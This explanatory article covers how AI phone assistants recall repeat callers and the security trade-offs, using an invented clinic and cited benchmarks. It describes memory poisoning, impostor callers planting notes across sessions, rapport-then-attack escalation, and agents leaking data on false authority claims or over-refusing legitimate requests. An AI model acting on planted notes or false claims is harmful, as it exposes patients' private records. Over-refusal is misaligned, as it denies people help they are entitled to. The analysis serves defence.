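# Remembering repeat callers: what stored notes do to an AI assistant's routing, privacy and security

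## How an assistant recognises a caller and recalls past calls

An AI phone assistant is a program, built on a language model, that answers calls or messages for a person or business (its operator). The model produces each reply from its context, which is the text available to it at that moment. This includes the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the surrounding software has added. A session is one call or conversation, and each session starts with a fresh context. Unless the software carries information over from earlier sessions, the assistant can't recognise a repeat caller, even one who rang ten minutes ago.

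Caller notes are the usual remedy. Software stores records or summaries of each session outside the model under an identifier, such as the caller's phone number, and looks them up when that identifier next appears. Several companies now sell this. Twilio (2026), which provides phone and messaging services to software developers, made its Conversation Memory generally available on 6 May 2026. Telnyx, a competitor, shows developers how to greet callers by name after looking up their number. Beside, which offers an AI receptionist for business phone lines, is rolling out Caller Memory in beta.

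With stored notes, a patient who explained a sore knee on Monday need not explain it again on Thursday. But these assistants also connect calls, change bookings and read information aloud, so a sensible operator gives them some defence against strangers who ask for things they should not have. An operator who designed that defence for an assistant without memory could assume that each call began with nothing known about the caller. Once the assistant stores notes, that assumption is no longer true, and the old defence may hold only under some conditions.

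The example here is an invented clinic whose assistant can put calls through to staff, take messages, move appointments and read out test results. A call put through by mistake wastes a little of a doctor's time, but a result read to the wrong person can't be taken back. Such a clinic is realistic, since the sample scripts in Telnyx's *Dynamic Variables* feature hospitals and cardiology departments, and another Telnyx example includes code that adds a summary of the call to the patient's health record. Twilio's *Conversation Memory overview* warns that the product is not eligible for work subject to HIPAA, the US law on health information, and is not intended for sensitive information about individuals. A clinic bound by that law would need another product, but it could work in much the same way.

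### Finding the record

Suppose a patient, Anna Berg, calls the clinic. The phone network delivers a number, which an operator that uses Telnyx can have passed on to its own server. According to Telnyx's *Memory*, the request Telnyx sends at the start of the call contains the channel (such as a phone call), the assistant's number, the caller's number, and a true-or-false field for whether the caller's number is verified. The field is true only if the call has the highest level of attestation (a phone company's signed statement of how far it vouches for the number shown) and Telnyx has been able to check that statement. Because this verifies only the number, nobody has yet checked who is using the phone.

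Telnyx also signs its request to the clinic's server and tells developers to check the signature, because otherwise anyone who knew the server's address could send it forged requests. The signature shows that the request came from Telnyx, but it adds no evidence that the caller is Anna.

The next step is to put the phone number in a standard format, because the matching software looks for exact matches and people and systems write the same number in many ways, with or without brackets, spaces or a country code. Twilio's *Identity Resolution* describes converting every phone number to E.164, the international format made up of a plus sign, the country code and the remaining digits. For example, (312) 555-0142 becomes +13125550142. The software then compares the converted number with the numbers on file.

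The comparison can find no record, one or several, and Amazon Connect, the call-centre service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, can respond differently to each result. Twilio's *Conversation Memory key terms* lists the corresponding actions as creating a new profile, adding to an existing one, or merging profiles. When a contact has more than one identifier, Twilio checks them in order of priority and uses the first match. A typical order puts the operator's own customer ID first and email second. Phone numbers come lower because people change them and phone companies reassign them.

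The system can mistakenly create two profiles for one person or merge two people into one. In Twilio's example of the first error, a customer named Jim sends a text message and, a week later, an email. Nothing links his email address to his phone number, so the system creates a second profile and Jim has to start from scratch. Twilio advises uploading profiles in advance with the identifiers already linked. The second error can occur because, according to Twilio's *Identity Resolution Settings endpoints*, each identifier must be unique to a profile, and a duplicate automatically triggers a merge. If the clinic's records listed the same landline for Anna and her adult son, the system would merge their profiles unless the operator's identity rules prevented it. That could put Anna's medical notes into her son's call.

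Beside has a simpler design. It keeps one name and one written summary for each number on each business line, so it stores two separate memories of a caller who rings two of a firm's lines. If several people share a phone, the receptionist greets all of them by the name it picked up most recently. Until a fix in November 2026, Beside's software also sometimes took the name of the business owner or a colleague from a past call and stored it as the caller's.

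### Fetching the notes

Once the clinic's server has found Anna's record, it can send Telnyx values for named variables, such as her name and the department she attends, along with a query that selects past conversations. Telnyx's sample query selects the five most recent conversations with the caller's number. Other queries can select every conversation the assistant has had with anyone, or those with a particular group of users over the past ten days. The operator therefore has to write the query's filter correctly to keep one patient's history out of another patient's call. The operator can also limit the results from each conversation to chosen "insights", which are a model's answers to set questions about the call.

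All this happens while the caller waits. Telnyx's server guide gives a default limit of 1.5 seconds for the reply, which the operator can raise to ten, but its page on memory gives one second. If the reply comes late, the call goes ahead without it. Preset defaults fill the variables, and any variable without a default stays as a raw placeholder. Even a regular caller will therefore sometimes reach an assistant that has no notes. If the clinic's assistant asks for extra proof of identity only when the lookup returns a warning, a slow server removes that check. Asking for proof by default keeps the check in place, at the risk of some inconvenience to Anna when the server is slow.

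Twilio can fetch notes throughout the conversation. Twilio's *Conversation Memory concepts* describes a search, called Recall, that matches stored notes by meaning as well as by wording. When the developer supplies no search query, Twilio infers one from the last ten turns of the conversation. With Twilio's own connector for agents, the search runs on every turn of a text exchange, while for voice calls the developer chooses how often to run it. Twilio (2026) defends retrieving notes selectively because processing a customer's full transcripts on every call is slow and expensive. Since the query can be drawn from the conversation, the caller has some influence over which notes come up. If Anna, or anyone else calling from her number, mentions her knee, the search will favour notes about it.

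At the start of a call, Beside's AI receptionist reads the earlier calls and texts with the caller's number on that line, most recent first and as many as will fit, along with any booked appointments and the short summary. This history includes what the staff did, so the receptionist should not quote a price that contradicts one a colleague texted the day before.

### What the model reads and what only code reads

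Stored notes stay outside the prompt between calls. When software fetches them for the model to use, they become text in the context, next to the operator's instructions and the caller's words.

In August, Twilio (2026) published a worked example of how a car dealer's assistant can save and recall customers' preferences. After a call ends, one model summarises it. A second model picks out the customer's preferences from the summary, and code saves them to the customer's profile. When the customer next calls, the program appends the stored memories to the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and adds an instruction to switch to the language named in the profile. The code restricts the saved preferences to four headings (model, colour, country and language), but it accepts any text as the value under a heading. Something a customer says in one call can therefore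 reappear, reworded by two models, among the instructions for the next, which makes memory poisoning (the planting of false or harmful notes) possible.

The same holds for assistants that process speech directly. Hutchison (2026), in *One Pepper, Every Door*, describes building the voice features of Pepper, a personal assistant that people can reach by phone. Each voice session opens with the same system prompt, memory and tools as a text session. When the model asks to use a tool, the request passes through the same gate as in text, which is the check that decides whether an action may go ahead. Hutchison kept the connection to the model on the company's server, despite a possible delay, because connecting directly from the user's device would have meant rebuilding the policy checks on every device or quietly losing them. In this design the model receives the notes, but a separate check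 decides whether it may act. How much protection that check gives depends on whether it also relies on the notes.

Some systems use memory without showing it to a language model. In AWS's *Last Agent and Last Queue Routing on Amazon Connect for Returning Callers*, a function looks up the caller's number in a table and, if it finds the number, returns the queue and human agent from the caller's last call. The system asks whether the call concerns the same matter and whether the caller wants the same department. A simple bot interprets the answers, and if both are yes, the system sends the call to that queue with raised priority. The table holds little beyond the number, the queue, the agent and an expiry time, by default three hours after the call, so there is no summary for a caller to influence. A false match can do little worse than move the wrong person up a queue and announce them to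 the agent as a returning caller.

Telnyx supports both arrangements in one assistant. In June, Telnyx (2026) introduced conversation workflows, which let an operator lay out a call as steps and the transitions between them. Some transitions are comparisons that Telnyx's software evaluates, such as whether the customer's tier is "enterprise" or whether the call lacks top-level attestation. On phone calls, these comparisons run before the model's turn and take precedence. The software offers the other transitions to the model as tools, each described in ordinary language, and the call moves on when the model selects one.

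Notes in the context can influence a transition that the model selects, but they affect a comparison made by code only if they supplied the value being compared. Suppose the clinic puts a call straight through to the knee surgeon if a variable records that the caller is under the surgeon's care. If the value comes from the clinic's appointment system, the rule is as reliable as that system and the match that found the caller's record. If a model extracted the value from something the caller said last week, a caller can get put through by having falsely claimed to be the surgeon's patient, even though the routing code is the same.

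The operator can also remove tools at particular steps. Telnyx gives the example of a message-taking step with the transfer tool switched off, so the model cannot use the tool there, whatever it has read.

### Writing new notes

When Anna calls on Thursday, the assistant greets her by name and moves her appointment. Just before hanging up, she says her son will probably call next time. The system then has to select which details from the call to store.

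On Telnyx, the operator writes the instruction that produces the note. Telnyx's *Creating Insights* gives a sample instruction for a summary of two or three sentences "for use as future context", covering key facts, decisions, preferences and follow-ups. Twilio's stored notes include observations, summaries and traits. Observations are loose phrases, such as a preference for email over phone, while summaries recap whole conversations. Traits are lasting facts, such as a name or subscription level, stored under fixed headings. Beside updates its summary after texts and after calls, whether the receptionist or the staff answered.

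A model can change the meaning of a caller's remark when it paraphrases it. "My son will probably ring next time" might be recorded as "son handles calls for patient", and an assistant that reads this a month later could mistake it for permission, even if nobody lied. Twilio tells its customers that generative AI makes mistakes and that they should review the resulting profiles.

Twilio compares each new observation with those already on the profile, then adds it, uses it to update an existing observation, or discards it. When a new statement directly contradicts an old one, the new one normally replaces it. In Twilio's example, a customer's favourite dish changes from sushi to pizza. The system discards a contradicting statement if it lacks concrete detail or supporting evidence. These criteria cover how recent, specific and well supported a statement is, but not how certain the system was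 of the speaker's identity. They are reasonable for food preferences but would be a poor way to decide who may hear Anna's results, because anybody who called from her number with a detailed enough story could replace what she had said.

The system mostly updates profiles after the conversation. The connector that supplies notes to the live agent can only read profiles, according to Twilio's *Core concepts*, and changes go through a separate interface. To alter a profile, a caller would ordinarily have to say something that the later extraction step picks up, then call again to benefit from the change.

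### Recognition and authentication

In all of these systems, the lookup only recognises a caller as someone who appears to have called before. Authentication requires the caller to prove their identity. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as a process in which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a cryptographic device, that is bound to an account. Seeing a caller's number on a screen does not provide that proof. Authorisation is the further step of deciding whether to grant access. Anna's son could prove that he is her son and still have no right to hear her results.

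NIST also defines "identifier" more strictly than the phone industry does. Under NIST's definition, an identifier belongs to a single entity within a given context and never passes to another. A phone number doesn't meet that definition as a label for a person, because phone companies reassign numbers and households share them. Vendors use the word for anything used to find the record, and this looser sense is more useful for describing how these products work.

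Amazon Connect has separate components for the two functions. One looks up a customer profile, and AWS's *Flow block definitions in the flow designer in Amazon Connect* lists another called "Authenticate Customer". An operator can build a call flow that includes the first but not the second. Whether that is acceptable for the clinic depends on the request. The assistant can take a message without proof of who is calling, but it needs proof before reading out results. Moving an appointment falls in between, because a stranger who moved Anna's would learn little but could make her miss it.

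A logged-in account puts these steps in a safer order, because the software fetches the account's memory only after the user signs in. ChatGPT's memory works this way for account holders, and OpenAI puts the controls in the account's settings. On a phone call, the order is usually reversed. The software uses the incoming number to fetch the notes before the caller speaks, and the caller proves their identity later, if at all. Unless the operator withholds sensitive notes until the caller passes a check, the assistant can have a patient's history in its context while it talks to an unverified caller.

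Two of OpenAI's phone lines require no account, but they treat callers' numbers differently. *1-800-ChatGPT*, which lets people talk to ChatGPT by phone, links conversations to the caller's number, as OpenAI mentions when it explains how to request or delete data. *AI phone support*, which answers routine questions about OpenAI's products, removes that link, and OpenAI says it cannot retrieve a caller's conversations afterwards. The support line also cannot submit a request, start an account review or connect the caller to a person, so an impersonator would have very little to gain.

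## The case for remembering callers

OpenAI's support line can do little for its callers, so little is lost when it forgets them. A clinic's assistant can do much more, and many of its callers have rung before. The operators argue that if the assistant remembers these people, they get through faster, repeat themselves less, and are less likely to be turned away by mistake. The assistant can also refuse someone who was abusive last time.

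Screening takes up honest callers' time as well as spammers'. In a letter in Daily Press' *A new app screens phone calls* (2026), someone who makes calls for work describes waiting for the voicemail, giving a name, a reason for the call or a phone number, and waiting again while the app checks a list. Some callers give up. Samsung tells its phone owners that they may see missed calls they never received, because the AI answered an unregistered number and the caller hung up. At a clinic, that caller could be a patient who needed a same-day appointment.

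Memory can help in three ways, and each needs a different kind of record. Letting known callers skip screening requires only a list of phone numbers. Choosing where to send a call requires a record of where the caller's last one went. Supplying background, such as Anna's sore knee, requires notes on what she said. An operator can adopt any of these uses without the others.

### Letting known callers skip the questions

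Researchers built systems of this kind before companies sold phone assistants based on large language models. *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020) introduced RobocallGuard, which screens incoming smartphone calls for robocalls (automated calls that play a recording). It lets known numbers ring through, drops calls from blocked numbers, and answers all other calls itself. It then asks who the caller is trying to reach, a question that a recording made for thousands of people can't answer. In a study with 21 users, the researchers found that the system preserved the experience of a typical phone call.

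Its successor, RoboHalt, sorts numbers in the same way but asks unknown callers more questions. In *Combating Robocalls with Phone Virtual Assistant Mediated Interaction*, Pandit, Sarker and colleagues (2023) explain that the list of trusted numbers can include the user's contacts, schools and hospitals. Callers on neither list must answer two to five questions, which RoboHalt picks partly at random. It may ask how it can help, ask the caller to repeat something, or deliberately misname the person they are calling to see if they object.

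Small models check whether each answer fits its question and attach a confidence score. RoboHalt adds up the evidence, counting the first answer at a third of its weight, the second at two thirds and later ones in full. It stops when the total passes a threshold set for a 5% error rate in either direction. If all the answers point the same way, stopping after two requires about 95% confidence in each, while stopping after three requires about 81%.

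To find out how people coped with this, the researchers recruited 40 students and relatives of students, who each made four calls through a web page on set topics such as booking an appointment. Callers spent an average of 23.8 seconds with RoboHalt before it decided about their call, with a median of 19 seconds and a maximum of 90. RoboHalt wrongly blocked 13 of the 160 calls (8.1%), and in ten of those the caller had stayed silent instead of answering every question. Blocked callers go to voicemail and the user receives a transcript, so the user can recover from the mistake.

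A caller on the trusted list avoids all of this, so the figures give a rough idea of how much recognition helps. But they come from people acting out calls, and real patients may be more tolerant or much less so. Repeat callers also improve without the assistant's help. RoboHalt wrongly blocked 5% of third and fourth calls, less than half the rate for the first two. (Pandit and colleagues give counts for the two halves that disagree by one call, which doesn't affect the comparison.) The callers had learned how to answer RoboHalt, though it had learned nothing about them. A clinic's regulars would probably do the same, so an operator who uses the overall error rate to estimate the benefit of memory will overstate it.

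Two widely known companies have built similar exemptions into their call screening. According to Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*, Call Screen, a feature of Pixel phones, uses the phone's contacts to decide whether to screen a call, so a user can exempt a number by saving it. On newer Pixels, the settings list first-time callers as a separate screening category, alongside spam and possibly faked numbers. When Call Screen answers, it asks who is calling and why, then either hangs up or rings the phone and shows the response. Because the user chooses the contacts, a caller can't gain an exemption through what they say during a call.

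*Tired of Screening Spam Calls?* (Markus, 2025) announced in September 2025 that the American phone company AT&T was testing a "digital receptionist" that runs in its network instead of on the customer's phone. The system uses several language models to talk to callers, and it assesses whether they are human, how urgent the call is and whether it meets the customer's criteria. It can take a message or accept a delivery window by itself. Customers can put friends, family or a doctor on a "Do Not Screen" list, and the network connects calls from those numbers without using AI.

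Leaving the AI out of a call also has a security benefit, because the caller can't manipulate the model. But the exemption then relies entirely on the caller's phone number, because nothing else checks who is calling.

Android Authority's *AT&T is launching a digital bouncer to block unwanted calls* (2025) reports that the receptionist also uses AT&T's network to tell whether the customer often interacts with a caller. This would save customers from keeping a complete list. But if the receptionist also lets frequent callers skip its questions, customers no longer choose every exemption.

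The trial began with "several" customers in North Texas, according to Dallas Innovates, and AT&T planned to add selected customers who opted in during the rest of 2025. As of early December 2026, AT&T does not appear to have announced a launch or an end to the trial. PYMNTS's *AT&T Turns to Autonomous AI Agents to Slash Fraud*, an undated article that mentions events of late 2025, still lists the receptionist among the company's early efforts. It reports that early trials suggest fewer disruptive calls and a better experience for users, but gives no figures. Customers outside the trial can exempt their contacts more simply, with a setting in AT&T's ActiveArmor app that stops it from blocking those contacts or sending them to voicemail.

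### Refusing known abusers

An assistant without memory treats an abusive caller as a new caller every time. If a man threatens a clinic's receptionists on Monday, the assistant may well put him through to them again on Tuesday. An assistant that keeps notes can send his calls to a manager or refuse them.

Pandit and colleagues tested how well a phone can block numbers with a bad record. In April 2022 they called a Pixel phone with the caller ID set to show the 200 numbers that had drawn the most complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission a month earlier. The phone's Call Screen feature blocked 52.2% of the calls, passed on 31.5% with a spam warning and let 16.5% through without one. The results were the same whether the researchers played an ordinary request, a robocall recording or silence. When they displayed the numbers of 200 ordinary businesses instead, the phone blocked none of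 the calls, even when the recording was obvious spam. They concluded that Call Screen decided mainly by number. Google's current help page describes a decision that follows the caller's answers, so the feature may perform differently now.

In that test, remembering bad numbers stopped about half of the calls from some of the most notorious ones. It can't stop calls from numbers without a record, and new numbers are cheap. Anna wants the clinic to recognise her and has no reason to hide her number, but someone the clinic has blocked has a good reason to use another phone. A list of abusers therefore works best against people who don't know they are on it or won't make the effort to avoid it. It can also block an innocent caller if a phone company reassigns a listed number. A clinic could limit that harm by letting entries on the list expire and by sending listed callers to a member of staff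 instead of hanging up.

### Choosing a destination and supplying background

AWS's routing for returning callers offers to send them back to the queue they reached last time. Whether this saves time depends on how often the guess is right. Suppose it takes eight seconds to ask Anna whether she is calling about the same matter, and 25 seconds to work out from scratch where her call should go. A correct guess saves her 17 seconds, while a wrong one adds eight. On average, she saves time if the guess is right more than 32% of the time (8/25).

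That is a low bar for someone who calls back within hours, and AWS's default three-hour expiry limits the guess to such calls. The calculation changes if the assistant acts on its guess without asking, because a wrong guess then sends Anna to the wrong department, where she has to explain herself to someone who can't help and wait for another transfer.

Background notes save patients from explaining their problem again. The assistant can ask Anna whether her knee exercises helped instead of asking what is wrong. This helps more when a patient has a long history or finds it hard to explain things in the clinic's language. But the notes can also make a call longer, for example if the assistant opens by asking about Anna's knee when she is calling about her son.

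### What the savings could amount to

On a hypothetical day, the clinic receives 100 calls, 60 of them from people it knows. If each of the 60 skips 25 seconds of screening, close to the average in the RoboHalt study, they save 25 minutes in total. Screening would also have wrongly turned away about two of them at an assumed rate of 3%, three at the 5% that RoboHalt's more practised callers experienced, and about five at the study's overall rate of 8.1%.

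An operator making the case for memory would do better to start with the refusals than with the 25 minutes saved. Two refusals a day comes to about 500 in a year of 250 working days, and some of those patients will have something urgent to discuss. The time saved is split among callers in amounts so small that many wouldn't notice, and the clinic's staff gain nothing if software was asking the questions anyway.

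The sources behind these figures did not compare similar callers with and without memory, which would be necessary to show the effect of memory. The RoboHalt study screened every caller, so it measured what a known caller might avoid but not calls from people the system recognised. The AT&T announcement contains no results from the trial.

Vendors' figures on missed calls, even if accurate, don't support the case for memory, because an assistant that forgets every caller would answer those calls too. Mobile News' *BT launches AI receptionist for businesses on any UK network*, published in October 2026, cites research commissioned by BT, the British phone company that sells the product. In that survey, 67% of small businesses missed at least one call on an average day that they believed cost them business. BT extrapolated from the survey to £3.7 billion a year in lost revenue.

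The clinic could run the comparison itself by having its software ignore the notes for a randomly chosen half of known callers for a few weeks. Staff would compare how long the calls lasted, how many went to the wrong department and how many patients rang again about the same problem within a week. They would also need to check how often the assistant misidentified the caller. Otherwise, a call in which it quickly reads Anna's appointment to her son would count as a success, because it was short and nobody rang back.

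Memory could also strengthen the clinic's defence against strangers. Screening all 100 callers for 25 seconds each takes about 42 minutes of their time. If the 60 known callers skipped screening, the clinic could question each of the other 40 for just over a minute in the same total time. It could also ask harder questions, because fewer honest people would have to answer them.

Sounding human is no longer strong evidence that a caller is human. Pandit and colleagues recruited people to attack RoboHalt, which screens callers by asking them questions. One attacker, who knew how it worked, wrote a program that transcribed each question and played a suitable prepared answer. After the attacker sped it up, the program got through on 96 of 100 calls. In 2023 the researchers did not try to stop callers using fully conversational AI, because they considered such systems uncommon and expensive. Companies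 now sell assistants that can hold those conversations. Even if a machine can answer every screening question, a record of whom the clinic has dealt with before is still useful, provided the caller really is the person on record. But if the clinic's assistant asks strangers harder questions, impostors have more reason to pose as someone the clinic knows.

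## The case for treating every caller as new

If the assistant treats every caller as new, an impostor gains nothing by posing as someone the clinic knows. A caller who says she is Anna Berg gets the same questions regardless of whether Anna has called before or how those calls went. The real Anna also has to answer them every time she calls. But the assistant starts each call under the conditions in which the clinic tested it, so the test results stay relevant as long as the model and the prompt stay the same.

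### What the clinic can promise

A security guarantee is a promise that, under stated conditions, no caller can obtain action Y without proof X. Suppose the clinic gives each patient a passcode in person. It could then promise that no caller will hear a patient's test results from the assistant without giving that patient's passcode during the same call.

If the promise omitted "that patient's", Anna's son could use his own passcode to hear her results. If it omitted "during the same call", the assistant could accept a passcode Anna gave last week. Even with both phrases, the promise does not establish that the caller is Anna, because she may have told her son the passcode. It also does not cover moving her appointment.

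If ordinary code compares the passcode and releases the results, and the results cannot reach the caller by another route, an engineer can read the code to check that only callers who give the correct passcode get them. If the model decides whether the caller has offered enough proof, the clinic has to have testers try to talk their way past the assistant and count how often they succeed. The resulting rate, such as 2% of attempts, applies to the kinds of caller and the conditions in the test.

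### What a test leaves out

*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents in 3,300 simulated phone calls to a fictional bank. Each agent had the same instructions and went through 100 scenarios three times. Every call had a fresh copy of the bank's database, so nothing that happened in one call could affect another. This made the comparison fair, but it also meant that the test covered only single sessions and no agent dealt with a returning caller.

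The agents resisted direct attempts to get around the bank's checks. For example, they handled all 33 calls correctly in a scenario about a branch-manager bypass. But 33 correct calls are weak evidence of a very low failure rate. An assistant that failed on 2% of calls would still handle 33 correctly about half the time. To rule out a failure rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, the clinic would need 149 test calls without a failure.

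A good result can also disappear when the conditions change. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that handle money and private data for a user. A language model played the attacker, posing as someone the user would trust. When GPT-5.4's prompt included added safety instructions, attacks in Chinese succeeded 0.6% of the time. With the same model and instructions, the figure was 45% when the attacker's messages also included text written as commands to the model.

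Stored notes also change the conditions under which the assistant was tested. A test of the clinic's assistant without memory measures how often callers get past its safeguards when the context contains only the operator's prompt and the current conversation. Once the software adds notes, the clinic needs to know that rate for every set of notes the assistant might read, including notes that a caller has influenced. The old test covers only empty notes, so it can't show whether the new rate is higher or lower. The rate could be lower, for instance, if the notes warn of an earlier fraud attempt.

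Stored notes can bypass even a check enforced by code. Suppose Anna gives her passcode on Monday and hears her results, and the software includes them in its summary of the call. On a Thursday call, the assistant's context contains those results before anyone has given a passcode. The code still protects the results database, but it doesn't protect this copy, which wouldn't exist if the assistant stored nothing.

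### How harmless calls can prepare a harmful one

Suppose a woman pretending to be Anna calls the clinic three times, and its software files the calls under Anna's record. On Monday she gives Anna's name and asks about opening hours. On Wednesday she asks how to prepare for a blood test. On Friday she thanks the assistant and mentions that the front desk has already checked her passcode. The assistant reveals nothing private in these calls, and someone reviewing them one at a time would find no fault. But the notes may now describe Anna as a friendly regular whose passcode the front desk has checked. The next week the woman asks for Anna's results and says she doesn't have the passcode with her.

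False claims of this kind sometimes work without any notes to support them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a platform for attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses. In one attack, the attacker claimed to be a verified billing specialist with authorisation already in place, and a telecoms agent gave out a customer's email address, phone number and postal address. The voice agents that Meyer and colleagues tested did better, correctly handling 29 of 33 calls in which the caller claimed to have passed the checks before.

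An assistant without memory can follow a simple rule of ignoring anything a caller says about earlier calls and asking for the passcode. An assistant with notes could do the same, but an operator who adds notes usually wants earlier calls to count for something, and the model then has to judge how much. The note that seems to confirm the woman's claim may only record that she made it.

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar kind of preparation within one conversation. In its simulated shop, one model serves customers and another plays a customer who wants something the shop's written policy forbids. The customer can't see the policy and changes tactics when the assistant resists, perhaps by pleading urgency or claiming that another member of staff has approved the request. The average failure rate across six models was 39%.

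In another version, the customer first asks for help with an unrelated task that the policy allows, such as naming a registered person to collect an order, and then begins the attack, for instance by asking the assistant to reissue a gift-card balance to a new email address. The average failure rate rose to 56%, and every model's rate rose by between 14 and 24 percentage points. Some of these failures were not successful attacks, because the researchers also counted cases in which the assistant refused the forbidden request but then failed to complete a permitted alternative.

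The extra length of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the rise. For two of the models, the failure rate was 40% in attacks of similar length without the harmless task and 57% with it. In a check on two models, resending the full policy just before the attack made almost no difference. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust and rapport built during the first task. Another possibility is that a model that has just granted one request tends to grant the next. The difference matters for the clinic because a summary could easily preserve the impression of a pleasant, genuine customer, but might lose the momentum of a conversation in which the assistant keeps saying yes.

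Attackers can use small requests to prepare for large ones in a similar way. He and colleagues describe attackers who first asked for a trivial sum, such as a ¥50 registration fee, and worked up to more than ¥3,000. The agents judged each payment separately and missed the escalation. Across eleven models, the success rate of attacks in Chinese ranged from 16.9% (GPT-6) to 84.3% (Qwen3-8B, a small open model). Agents that had tools for checking claims seldom used them, and every model verified fewer than a third of the claims it could have checked.

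*Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same laboratory, gave the attacker forged documents, images and websites. It reports that attacks succeeded between 7.1% and 34.5% of the time against seven models. The most resistant model, Claude Opus 5, also refused 32.1% of legitimate requests. A clinic that relied on this kind of caution to protect its patients would also turn many of them away.

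All these attacks take place within a single conversation. So do the 18,648 simulated scams in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) and the 300 online-housing cases that Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) used in *Beyond Detection* to test whether models would step in to protect a user. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) come closer to the woman's plan in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*. They simulated 900 attacks on people and counted an attack as successful if the attacker won the victim's trust for later use, but they did not simulate the later conversation.

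Experiments with several sessions exist, but they study other attacks. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, observe that existing prompt-injection benchmarks stop at the session in which the malicious text first appears. Their own tests follow planted instructions into later sessions, but the attacker hides them in material such as emails and web pages and never talks to the assistant.

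None of these studies measures how well a caller can earn goodwill in one call and use it in another. The clinic could measure this by adapting the shop experiment. Testers would complete a harmless task, hang up, and let the software write its notes as usual. They would then attack in a new session, with the assistant reading those notes in half the trials and no notes in the rest.

### How repeated calls add up

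An attacker who fails can call again. If each call succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* calls succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For illustration, the table below assumes a success rate of 2% per call for an assistant without notes and 30% for one that reads a misleading note the attacker planted.

| Assumed success rate per call | At least one success in 3 calls | In 10 calls | In 20 calls | Calls needed for an even chance |
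|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no notes) | 6% | 18% | 33% | 35 |
| 30% (misleading note) | 66% | 97% | 99.9% | 2 |

An attacker with a planted note has an even chance of getting a patient's results after two calls, which the clinic is unlikely to notice. Without the note, the attacker needs 35 calls for the same chance, and that many requests for one patient's results should attract attention.

The size of this effect depends on the jump from 2% to 30%, which is far steeper than anything the shop experiment found. A harmless task there raised the failure rate by a little over two fifths. The same proportional increase would take the clinic's rate from 2% to about 2.9%, and the chance that at least one of ten calls succeeds would rise from 18% to 25%. A jump to 30% is more plausible for a note that appears to confirm who the caller is than for one that records a few pleasant chats. Planting the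 note may also fail. If it works half the time, the chance that at least one of ten later calls succeeds falls from 97% to about 58%.

The calculation also treats the calls as independent, and an older experiment suggests that they are not. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would enforce a rule to authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions. An attacker made four attempts at each of 30 retail scenarios. Against GPT-4o, 2.5% of attempts succeeded, and 6.7% of scenarios had at least one success, compared with the 9.6% expected if attempts were independent. There were only three successes, in two scenarios, so this result proves little alone. The gap is much larger for Qwen2.5-70B, a weaker model. Against it, 31.7% of attempts succeeded, which would imply at least one success in 78% of scenarios if attempts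 were independent, but the actual figure was 47%.

The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, and every attempt failed in others, so an average rate overstates what a caller gains by repeating an approach that never works. However, the simulated attackers did not learn from earlier attempts, whereas a real caller could drop an approach that failed and reuse one that worked, possibly on another patient's record.

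### Forgetting the attackers

The table also supports the main objection to an assistant without memory, which is that it treats an attacker's twentieth call like the first. If each call has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about a third. Making the calls may take the attacker very little effort. *ScamAgents* (Badhe, 2025) describes a system in which language models plan and write scam calls, with software that can turn the script into speech.

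Callers can also use what they learned on earlier calls, even if the assistant keeps no record of them. Meyer and colleagues found that voice agents often refused to act for an unverified caller but revealed which detail was wrong. The agents handled only 13 of 33 calls correctly when the caller probed for this information. Suppose an impostor has to guess two details, each with ten plausible values, and can try one pair per call. If the assistant says only that the details don't match, the impostor may need 100 calls. If it says which detail is wrong, ten are enough. The clinic's assistant should therefore give the same answer to every failed check, whether or not it remembers callers.

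An assistant that treats every caller as new discards the evidence that earlier failed attempts provide. *FraudBench* (Pai and Xian, 2026) contains 107 attacks on a simulated bank in which the right response to a request can depend on what happened earlier. A request to activate a card may be fine from a customer with a clean history and unsafe after several failed attempts. The four models tested defended against 49.5% to 64.5% of the attacks, and against four to nine of the 17 with the longest chains of requests. These are preliminary results from one trial per attack, judged by a language model. The models had access to the whole conversation, whereas an assistant without memory would lose the earlier part if the caller hung up and rang back.

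The clinic can keep that evidence without giving the model any notes. In one of the examples from Pai and Xian, repeated failures lock a card until the customer verifies their identity at a branch. The lock is on the card, so it works no matter who calls or from what number. The clinic could similarly count failed requests on Anna's record and stop giving out her results by phone after three in a day. The count would need to include every call in which someone asks for her results and doesn't give the right passcode, because a persuasive caller may never offer one. A separate program could look for such requests in each transcript before the clinic deletes it.

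If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, limiting an attacker to three attempts instead of twenty reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from 33% to 6%. With a planted note and a 30% chance per attempt, the same limit would leave a 66% chance. Rate limits are therefore much more effective when notes haven't raised the chance that each attempt succeeds, which strengthens the case for an assistant without memory.

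A limit on each record doesn't stop an attacker who will take any patient's results. At a 2% success rate, 1,500 calls, three about each of 500 patients, would produce about 30 disclosures. The clinic receives around 100 calls a day, so it also needs to count failed requests across all patients and alert staff if the total climbs. Limiting calls from each phone number would also help, but an attacker can get round that by changing numbers.

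Counters can also cause harm. Anybody who knows Anna's name could lock her out by making three bad calls, and she might be waiting for an urgent result. A lock that expires the next day, or that staff can lift when she visits, limits the damage. The attacker still can't use the counter to obtain her results, because it can only block access to them.

The clinic would need a fuller security log to detect attacks that leave no obvious failures to count. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) compared ways of detecting attacks spread over many sessions. One detector judged each session separately, another read every message in order, and a third read only the 50 fragments a ranking program had selected as most informative. When the attacks were rewritten so that no single session gave them away, the first two detectors lost about half of their ability to detect them, while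 the third remained effective. The study is small, with 54 scenarios in each set, it used models from only one company, and its author works for a security firm. Azarafrooz also warns that harmless-looking messages from separate sessions can combine into an instruction that misleads the detector.

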